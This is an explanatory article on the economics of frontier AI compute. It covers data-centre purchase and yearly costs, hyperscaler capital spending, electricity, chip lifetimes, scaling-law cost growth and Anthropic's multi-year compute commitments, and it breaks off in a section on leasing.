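# Capital intensity of frontier AI: data centres, electricity and whether AI favours owners of physical capital

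## What capital intensity means and what an AI data centre costs

Capital intensity is how much an activity relies on long-lived assets, such as machines and buildings, compared with what it earns or what it pays its staff. An oil refinery is highly capital-intensive, while a law firm is hardly capital-intensive. For most of their history, software companies resembled law firms because they paid programmers to write a product once and could then copy it for almost nothing. Artificial intelligence (AI) has changed this for the largest of them. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, run on specialised computers in data centres. The biggest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each and draw as much electricity as a city.

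This expense has led people to argue about who gains from AI. Some expect advantage and income to pass from skilled workers, such as researchers and programmers, to those who can fund or own the computing plant. Others reply that which company leads still depends on ideas, or that chip sellers and firms using the models do better than data centre owners. A more distant possibility is that machines will do nearly all work, in which case nearly all income might go to whoever owns them. Judging these positions requires knowing what the plant is, who pays for it and how quickly it wears out.

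"Capital" in this argument means physical plant, such as chips, buildings and power equipment, though in everyday speech it also covers company shares. A shareholder in an AI laboratory that leases all its computers owns no plant, and a fall in the price of computing would help that shareholder but hurt the owner of the chips.

### Training, inference and the chips they need

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn a request into a reply. During training, the computer works through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. Inference is using the finished model to answer a request. Both use compute, the computing capacity that specialised chips in data centres supply.

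Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, that a recent frontier training run takes around 100 septillion calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one of these calculations each second, the run would take about 400 million years. A single reply takes some 100 trillion calculations, so a training run equals about a trillion replies, or a thousand for each of the roughly one billion people who were using ChatGPT every week in June 2026. A popular model can therefore use more compute answering users than its final training run did. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more per request than a chatbot does. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies also use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as they do on the final run.

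The individual calculations are simple, and most are part of multiplying large grids of numbers, which is why AI uses special chips. An ordinary processor has a small number of versatile cores and does varied tasks largely in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that carry out the same operation at the same time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) put the gain in speed at several orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand or more. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job with a different design.

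Companies train frontier models on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which engineers pack close together because the chips must constantly exchange partial results. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the industry's standard unit, a cabinet or "rack" from the chip designer Nvidia. It is a little over two metres high, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips and then cool the liquid with large chillers outside the building. An AI data centre therefore costs more than an ordinary one because of its cooling and power equipment as well as its chips.

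### Who makes, owns and uses the plant

Several industries make the hardware that AI runs on. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most AI chips, but other companies manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Memory makers such as Micron supply components that are tightly integrated with the processor. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble chips into servers and racks. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of this hardware chain as oligopolies with high profit margins, which is one reason to think suppliers may capture much of the gain.

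Developers then acquire land and put up the buildings, and other companies provide power. A site can take electricity from the public grid, generate its own with gas turbines from makers such as Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, or do both. Cloud companies own data centres and lease the capacity to customers, often at an hourly rate per GPU. The three largest cloud businesses, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, hold about 65% of the world market. AI laboratories train the models and sell access to them, by subscription or by the amount of text a customer processes.

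Only some companies combine these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models and sells all three. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly leased computing capacity. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building the campus, the software and cloud company Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Gas turbines on the site supply the first power, with a grid connection to follow. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, SpaceXAI is both the owner of the data centre and the laboratory using it.

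Leasing can make an AI laboratory look light on capital even when it depends completely on capital that another company owns. When OpenAI leases compute at Abilene, for example, the chips count as Oracle's plant, and OpenAI's accounts show a running expense. Carpinelli and colleagues name talent and compute as the largest costs of AI laboratories. The argument about researchers and plant owners depends on the balance between these two costs, regardless of who owns the chips.

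### Capital intensity, substitution, economic rent and the labour share

There are two common ways to measure capital intensity. One divides spending on plant by revenue, and investors prefer it because both numbers appear in company accounts. The other compares plant with payroll, and is more informative about how income is divided between owners and workers. If the price of compute halved and sales volumes stayed the same, a cloud company's ratio of plant to revenue would double, but its ratio of plant to payroll would not change.

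A high ratio of plant to payroll does not settle whether plant can take the place of people. For that, economists use the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces another. Suppose the price of compute falls by 10% relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories respond by using 15% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1.5. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, and the dividing line sits at 1 because of what happens to the money. For small changes, spending on compute relative to spending on researchers rises by roughly

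(elasticity − 1) × (percentage fall in the relative price of compute).

If the elasticity is 1.5, a 10% fall in the price of compute raises the compute bill by about 5% relative to the wage bill, so the owners of compute receive a larger share of the total. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same fall lowers the compute bill by about 5% relative to the wage bill, and researchers receive a larger share. People who agree about every price in the industry can therefore still expect opposite outcomes if they disagree about the elasticity.

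Economic rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in supply, whether or not anything is leased. A data centre might need to bring in $8.5 billion a year to cover all its costs, including an ordinary return for the people who financed it. If customers pay $8.5 billion, the owner earns a return on capital but no economic rent. If a shortage of compute drives the price up to $10 billion, the extra $1.5 billion is economic rent, and it will last until new supply arrives. The data-centre owner may not keep it. A chip designer with no close rival can raise its prices and take most of it, and so might the owner of a site with a grid connection where connections are scarce.

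The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. If a country produces $100 of income and its workers receive $60, the labour share is 60%. Economists also calculate these shares for industries and single firms. A low labour share in one firm does not necessarily lower the national figure, because the firm's suppliers may pay a lot in wages.

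### What the hyperscalers spend

The largest builders of AI data centres are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Analysts call them hyperscalers, and some lists add Oracle. Their capital expenditure, the money they spend on assets that last for years, is the best public record of the build-out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally on the website Platformonomics, counted more than $210 billion for the four in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought the total for the year so far to over $515 billion. The companies' guidance for the whole of 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta.

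The figures below for 2020 to 2022 come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and those for 2023 to 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The two series differ by about 4% at most where they overlap, so joining them introduces little error.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | Vanguard |
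| 2021 | $131 billion | Vanguard |
| 2022 | $159 billion | Vanguard |
| 2023 | $155 billion | Platformonomics |
| 2024 | $251 billion | Platformonomics |
| 2025 | $416 billion | Platformonomics |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (company guidance) | Fitzgerald |

Spending has risen more than sevenfold in six years, and almost all of the rise came after 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but data centres take years to plan and equip, and Google needed more than a year to speed up its building significantly. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 72% a year to the spending of the four companies plus Oracle between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, which means spending doubled about every fifteen months.

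Revenue has grown too, but much more slowly. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) calculates that the four companies' revenues grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025 and their capital expenditure by 60%. At those rates, a company's ratio of capital expenditure to revenue would rise by 37% in one year (1.60 divided by 1.165 is 1.37). Microsoft's ratio rose from 29% in 2024 to 39% in 2025, Meta's reached 44%, and all four companies set records.

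Forecasts for 2026 were higher still. Early in the year, before most of the companies raised their spending plans, CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* projected capital expenditure at 54% of revenue for Meta, 47% for Microsoft, 46% for Alphabet, 25% for Amazon and 86% for Oracle. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, when its revenue was running at half a trillion dollars a year. Annualised, that spending is about 41% of revenue.

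Amazon's low figure is misleading because its shops bring in a lot of revenue but need few GPUs. AWS, its cloud business and the largest in the world, invested over 50% of its revenue in 2024 and over 75% in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* puts AWS's capital expenditure at $48.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 17% more than in the first, which implies about $41.5 billion for the first quarter. Techzine's *Quarterly results* gives AWS's first-quarter revenue as $37.6 billion, so its capital expenditure exceeded its revenue that quarter.

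The totals cover whole companies, so they include Amazon's warehouses and lorries (AWS accounted for 72% of Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025) and servers for web search, video and ordinary cloud services. The hyperscalers do not publish a separate figure for AI. Some of the recent increase also reflects higher prices rather than larger purchases. Amazon blamed more expensive memory for its increase from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to the same cause, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reported.

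The totals can also be too low, because capital expenditure leaves out plant that a company takes on an ordinary operating lease. In July 2026 Microsoft changed the expected life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, which under accounting rules turned some future data-centre leases into operating leases. Its capital expenditure guidance for 2026 dropped from $190 billion to $175 billion, although it planned to spend as much as before. (The later cut to $170 billion reflected late deliveries of capacity from other firms.) Meta holds only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will pay to lease the buildings when they open. Differences in capital expenditure between companies may therefore reflect differences in their leasing arrangements.

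None of these adjustments changes the scale of the spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of the country's gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier. The four hyperscalers and Oracle accounted for 13% of all capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts' forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026) put their share at 52% by 2028. Their capital expenditure now takes up nearly all the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, and by the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were each spending more cash than they took in.

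### The purchase price of a gigawatt

The industry measures a large data centre by its power, usually in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million American homes. The figure can refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole site, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that at peak load a whole site needs 1.2 times the power of its computing equipment if a hyperscaler runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise.

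Epoch AI currently estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion to build per gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and the network that connects them account for $26 billion, and buildings, land and utility works for $12 billion. Per gigawatt of whole-site power, the cost is about $30 billion, because some of that power never reaches a computer. An older estimate of $44 billion, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), is still cited. It includes $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, but it uses different inputs and so should not be combined with the yearly costs below.

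Epoch AI lists two data centres that already have more than a gigawatt of computing equipment, Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Abilene is next at 824 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* values New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and Abilene at $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt in each case. The two figures match because Epoch applies the same cost per watt to every site, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate. Alphabet provides better evidence. It told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, which is close to Epoch's split of 68% to 32%. Carpinelli and her co-authors find a similar proportion for a single rack, estimating that it costs about $4.5 million to install, with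 roughly two-thirds of that for the rack itself.

For a sense of proportion, $38 billion is about what Meta spent on all its capital projects in 2024.

### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

A chip bought today earns money for several years, while electricity and wages have to be paid continually. Adding these costs together requires converting the chip's purchase price into a yearly cost. That yearly cost includes a share of the price, plus the interest to lenders and the return to shareholders that the owner must pay for as long as their money is tied up in the chip.

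The standard method works as for a mortgage. Let P be the purchase price, n the useful life in years, and r the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. The owner wants a constant yearly sum A that repays P over n years with interest. A payment due in one year is worth A/(1+r) today, a payment due in two years is worth A/(1+r)^2, and so on. Setting the sum of all n payments equal to P and solving for A gives

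A = P × r(1+r)^n / ((1+r)^n − 1).

The fraction that multiplies P is the capital recovery factor. Epoch AI models a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by an American hyperscaler, and uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Each dollar spent on servers and networking therefore costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings costs 13 cents. Many pairs of r and n produce these factors; a required return of 9%, for example, gives 0.24 for a life of about five and a half years and 0.13 for a life of about fourteen.

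Of the 24 cents a year, 18 repay the price over five and a half years, and the other 6 are the return to whoever supplied the money. For the building, at the same 9%, repayment takes about 7 cents and the return about 6. These returns are income to owners of capital, but they are not economic rent, because without them nobody would finance the next data centre.

Applying the factors to the purchase prices gives $6.2 billion a year for servers and networking ($26 billion × 0.24) and $1.6 billion for the buildings and the rest ($12 billion × 0.13), a total of $7.8 billion. Epoch AI's total, including running costs, is about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Its previous model, for a smaller site with an older generation of Nvidia servers, came to $10.8 million per megawatt.

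| Item | Purchase price | Recovery factor | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | 0.24 | $6.2 billion |
| Buildings, land and utility works | $12 billion | 0.13 | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | – | – | $0.59 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water | – | – | remainder, roughly $0.1 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | – | about $8.5 billion |

The remainder in the fourth row is what is left after rounding the other rows, so it could easily be two or three times as large. The table also simplifies the treatment of land. Land does not wear out, so Epoch counts only the yearly return on the money tied up in it, which is what the formula gives when n becomes very large and the factor shrinks to r. The simplification makes little difference, because even at a million dollars an acre and a 9% return, the Abilene site's 875 acres would cost less than $80 million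 a year, under 1% of the total.

Taxes are low partly because of political choices. The model sets sales tax at zero because most American states exempt data-centre equipment, and it allows for the property tax reductions that large sites have obtained. A site would cost more in a place with less generous tax breaks, or if it generated its own power, since Epoch assumes the grid supplies all the electricity.

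### Electricity

The electricity bill follows from four inputs in Epoch AI's model. The computing equipment can draw 1 gigawatt, or 1 million kilowatts. For every kilowatt that it uses, the site as a whole uses 1.14, mostly because of cooling. The equipment runs on average at 71% of its capacity. And a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents, an average of industrial prices across American states weighted by where data centres are. The working is short:

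- 1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 = 809,400 kW, the average load
- 809,400 kW × 8,760 hours = 7.09 billion kWh a year
- 7.09 billion kWh × $0.0834 = $0.59 billion a year

Electricity makes up 7% of the data centre's yearly cost. If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly cost would rise from $8.5 billion to about $9.1 billion.

The inputs are debatable, but electricity remains a small share of the total cost under other reasonable assumptions. Large AI data centres run at an average of 60% to 80% of capacity, which puts the annual electricity bill between $0.50 billion and $0.67 billion. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the overhead of 1.14 for specialised AI sites in 2023 and an average of 1.43 for all American data centres, which would raise the bill to $0.74 billion. The highest estimate, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, is $1.3 billion a year, from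 Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the broker Bernstein. It assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and matches a full gigawatt running continuously. That bill would be about 14% of the total in Epoch's model.

Electricity can be a small share of a data centre's cost and still hold up construction, because $26 billion of servers earn nothing at a site with no grid connection. Because that share is small, chip owners can afford to pay far more than the usual price for power that comes early, which gives anyone with power to sell a strong bargaining position.

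### Chip life and the cost of money

The useful life of the chips matters far more than electricity. Epoch AI reports that the same data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years, and about $7 billion a year if it lasted seven. That $6 billion difference is ten times the electricity bill.

At a required return of 9%, the formula gives a recovery factor of 0.395 for a three-year life and 0.199 for a seven-year life, so $26 billion of servers and networking costs $10.3 billion a year if it lasts three years and $5.2 billion a year if it lasts seven. Shortening the life from the model's base case to three years adds $4.5 billion a year, while extending it to seven saves only about $1.5 billion.

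The annual cost of buildings depends much less on their assumed useful life. Extending it from 15 to 25 years, as Microsoft did, would save less than $0.3 billion a year on $12 billion of buildings at a 9% discount rate.

Company accounts assume useful lives towards the long end of the range. Alphabet depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years in most cases. Amazon had also used six years, but in 2025 it cut this to five for some of its equipment. These accounting lives are forecasts, and investors disagree about whether customers will still pay well for a five-year-old chip.

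The required return r differs between owners. With lives still at five and a half years for the computing equipment and fourteen for the buildings, a company that can raise money at 5% pays about $6.7 billion a year for its plant, while one that must offer 12% pays about $8.5 billion for identical machines and buildings. The difference of $1.8 billion a year is three times what either spends on electricity. These figures are only an illustration, but they show one way in which a capital-intensive industry favours companies that already have money and the trust of lenders, regardless of who has the better researchers.

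### The people who run it

A finished data centre employs very few people relative to its cost. Rasgon calls the staffing minimal and the labour cost negligible. The article that reports this gives a figure of eight to ten people for a 20-gigawatt complex. The 20 gigawatts must be a misprint, since the 99 AI data centres in Epoch's database have only 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment between them.

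Suppose, as a deliberately high guess, that a 1-gigawatt site employed 1,000 people at $100,000 a year each. Its payroll would be $100 million, or 1.2% of the yearly cost, against $7.8 billion for plant. By the payroll measure of capital intensity, the site would spend at least $78 on plant for every dollar of wages, and probably few workplaces have a higher ratio.

Owners of capital receive less than 99% of the money, because some of it pays wages. Construction employs many people for a short time, including around 3,000 at Abilene in July 2025. More important, the $26 billion for servers and networking is revenue to other companies, which pay engineers in California to design the chips, technicians in Taiwan to make them and workers in Mexico to assemble the racks. Carpinelli and her co-authors found that the American boom in technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to growth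 in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 after subtracting imports. Much of the labour income from an American data centre therefore goes to people who work elsewhere, and a good part of it goes to people in other countries. The split of the purchase price between wages and profit for the chip designers and manufacturers depends on the margins those companies can charge.

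## The view that funding for compute decides who leads

People who hold this view think that competition to build the best models has become competition to pay for compute. They accept that researchers matter, but say that researchers need a very large supply of chips to test their ideas at the scale where the leading laboratories work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that compute would be "the currency of the future". In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the policy researcher Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Computational Power and AI* the same year that dependence on scarce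 compute strengthens the few companies that control it.

The argument starts from the observation that more compute improves a model by a predictable amount, but each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous spending. Training costs the same however many people use the model, and few firms have enough customers, or enough money from other sources, to cover that cost.

### Why each improvement costs more than the last

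In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss of each, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute reduces the loss by 3.4% (1 − 2^(−0.05)), and ten times the compute reduces it by 11%. If chip prices stay the same, a laboratory that has spent $10 million on a model must spend $100 million to reduce the loss by 11%, and $1 billion to reduce it by 11% again. Later researchers found better ways to divide compute between larger models and more text, but the returns still diminished similarly.

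The formula describes how well a model predicts, but not how useful it is or what customers will pay for it. A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. Still, a laboratory can use the formula to estimate roughly what a bigger training run will achieve before paying for it, which helps it raise the money from investors.

Epoch AI (2026) describes progress in AI as "dominated by scale". By its count, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which offsets part of the cost. If both rates apply together, the compute for a frontier training run becomes about 3.4 times as expensive every year (5 divided by 1.49).

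### How training costs have grown

The standard historical estimate is lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues' *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Their main method spreads the cost of the chips over their working life, counts the share used by the training run, and adds electricity. A second method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price. The third, which they could apply to only a few models, also includes staff pay and the compute for experiments. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, chips and staff were the two largest expenses.

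The 95% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 2.0 to 3.1. Over eight years, a rate of 2.0 multiplies the cost by about 260, the central estimate by about 1,100, and a rate of 3.1 by about 8,500. A companion article, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Costs seem to have risen more slowly since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run over time, adjusted for inflation, using Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about twofold a year. At 2.4-fold a year, it would have risen eighteenfold. Laboratories now disclose little about their training runs, so the most expensive ones may be missing from the database.

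The cost of a single training run understates the cost of competing, because laboratories use far more compute on experiments and on serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. A newcomer that raised enough money for one record-breaking training run could cover only a few days of spending at Anthropic's rate.

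### The advantage of having many customers

Suppose a laboratory spends F on developing a model and c on answering each request. With Q requests, the average cost per request is F/Q + c. A laboratory with the same F but ten times as many requests as a rival has a tenth of the development cost per request, even if its chips and engineers are no better.

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the sizes. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and less than a third of it went on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion. That leaves about $6.5 billion, mostly for research. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, so research compute took about 40 cents of each dollar of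 revenue and serving customers took 15. A rival with a tenth of the revenue and the same research programme would need to spend $4 on research compute for every dollar it earned. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, which is more than the whole compute bill. The figure probably includes pay and other research expenses.)

Anthropic gained this advantage quickly as it grew. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. Compute spending then rose from about 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58 cents in the third. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that revenue rose by 47% between those quarters, while the compute bill rose by 77% to $9.86 billion.

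The cost of one model is fixed, but the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising. A larger market can usually support more companies, because each can cover its fixed costs with a smaller share of sales. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why this can fail where firms compete by spending on quality. As the market grows, the leaders spend more on quality, which raises the cost of entry. Frontier AI fits his account well so far, although customers might decide that an older, cheaper model is good enough.

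Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a laboratory pays for training before anyone knows what the model is worth. A company that already owns a cloud business and popular software has a further advantage because it can reserve scarce chips, spread the cost over many products and offer the model to existing customers. Vipra and Korinek predicted monopoly only for the most capable models. They expected intense competition among less capable ones, and the low-cost models from Chinese laboratories are consistent with that.

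### Reserving capacity years ahead

Even a well-funded laboratory can't buy frontier-scale compute on demand. The fastest builders take somewhat less than two years to turn empty land into a working data centre, and chips and power must also be ordered in advance. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

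Companies that order compute late pay more for it. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company's explanation, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, was that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year ones, and had taken a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The short-term purchases equalled about half the quarter's compute bill. A company that no supplier trusts with a long contract would have to pay such prices for all its compute.

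Anthropic disclosed these terms because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its October 2026 prospectus told investors that developing frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A prospectus has to list whatever might go wrong, so its warnings tend to be strongly worded, and the contracts are better evidence of what the company believes.

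### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for these contracts range from about $540 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. Forlini added $417 billion of signed deals to an estimate of $125–150 billion for further capacity on Google's TPU chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) added up seven contracts. Kahn started with cloud services and then included leased chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a round figure of $800 billion. All four used the October filing, in which Anthropic left its own total blank. Anthropic supplied a total on 2 November and raised it slightly on 10 November.

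| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | Signed deals of $417 billion, plus estimated payments for TPU capacity in 2028–2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment, 70% of it non-cancellable |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud services, plus leased chips |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases in the filing of 2 November |
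| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, in the filing of 10 November |

The official total is broader than Forlini's in one way and narrower in another. It includes leases that she lists separately, among them $125.2 billion over five years for equipment in data centres dedicated to Anthropic. It leaves out the TPU estimate, because those payments depend on how much capacity arrives and at what price. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts all such open-ended estimates at $150–175 billion. It also reports that $213.8 billion of the official total covers agreements that have exercisable termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or obtaining permits. Two sums with the 2 November figures give the range:

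- $895.4 billion − $213.8 billion = $681.6 billion without those agreements
- $895.4 billion + $150–175 billion = $1,045–1,070 billion if everything goes ahead

The timing of the payments is a better guide to who can compete than their total. According to the latest filing, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The payments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It would have to grow by more than 70% to match the compute payments, before the company paid any staff. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, $117 billion would pay for nearly 14 gigawatts of computing equipment, though less after the lessors' profit.

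Much of this is take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Sean spreads these evenly over the contracts and gets about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can leave at little or no notice. To sign contracts like these, a company needs either enormous reserves or backers whom suppliers trust. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public.

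### How companies and countries divide the compute

Companies have replaced governments as the main owners of the largest AI computers. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports on a 2025 Epoch AI study of 500 systems. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80%. Systems in the United States had 75% of the computing power on the list and those in China had 15%, while Britain, Germany and Japan, which had been strong in traditional supercomputing, had marginal roles. The study covered a sample of systems. Customers abroad can also lease chips through a cloud service, so a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it.

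The hyperscalers' capital expenditure, more than $700 billion in 2026, is a rough guide to which companies own AI compute. Use of compute is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending is growing faster than that, even though each dollar buys more computing power every year. Unless they are paying much higher prices than before, the two companies are using a growing share of the world's AI compute.

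Even a country as large as China can be far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, growing from 7% to 100% takes about 27 months, so Horinger is roughly as powerful as the largest site was in the second half of 2024. But one site is only a rough measure of a country's whole industry, since a country can build many.

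Universities have fallen further behind. Marciniak cites figures from Stanford's AI institute showing that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. He also describes a study by Ahmed and Wahed of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences, which found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground as deep learning spread, while lower-ranked universities lost it. Ahmed and Wahed identify unequal access to compute as an important reason. Companies have also hired many academics at salaries that universities don't match, so compute can't be the only reason. Compute also affects the choice of research topics. A department that relies on a company's models or donated cloud credits may find it harder to repeat the company's experiments independently or to test its systems for safety.

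### Public computing programmes

Many people who worry about this concentration want governments to pay for shared computers. In January 2023 an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to compute and data for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later, partly with computing time that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies donated. At the rate of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, the proposed $2.6 billion would last less than four weeks.

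European machines are small by the same standard. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, and JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000. Each GH200 contains a processor of the same generation as Nvidia's H100, the chip Epoch AI uses to compare computing capacity. Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, so Isambard-AI has about 0.4% of its capacity and JUPITER about 1.6%. Machines of this size are valuable for academic research, training smaller models and checking companies' claims, but they would not let a university or a medium-sized state train a frontier model.

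Some critics of concentration oppose such programmes in their usual form. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), AI Now and the research institute Data & Society objected to the American plan because a public programme that leases capacity from the big cloud companies would send them public money and make researchers more dependent on them. Vipra and Korinek instead proposed that competition authorities stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the products that other firms build on its models, and that regulators set standards for safety, privacy and reliability. Under this approach, few firms would train frontier models, but regulators would try to limit what those firms could do with their position.

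### Leasing, and the power of lessors

The main objection to this view is that Anthropic reached the frontier while owning almost no physical capital. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, or 3% of its revenue, while Microsoft and Meta were spending 40% or more of theirs. If a laboratory can lease the compute it cannot buy, good researchers and a good product may be enough to attract other people's capital.

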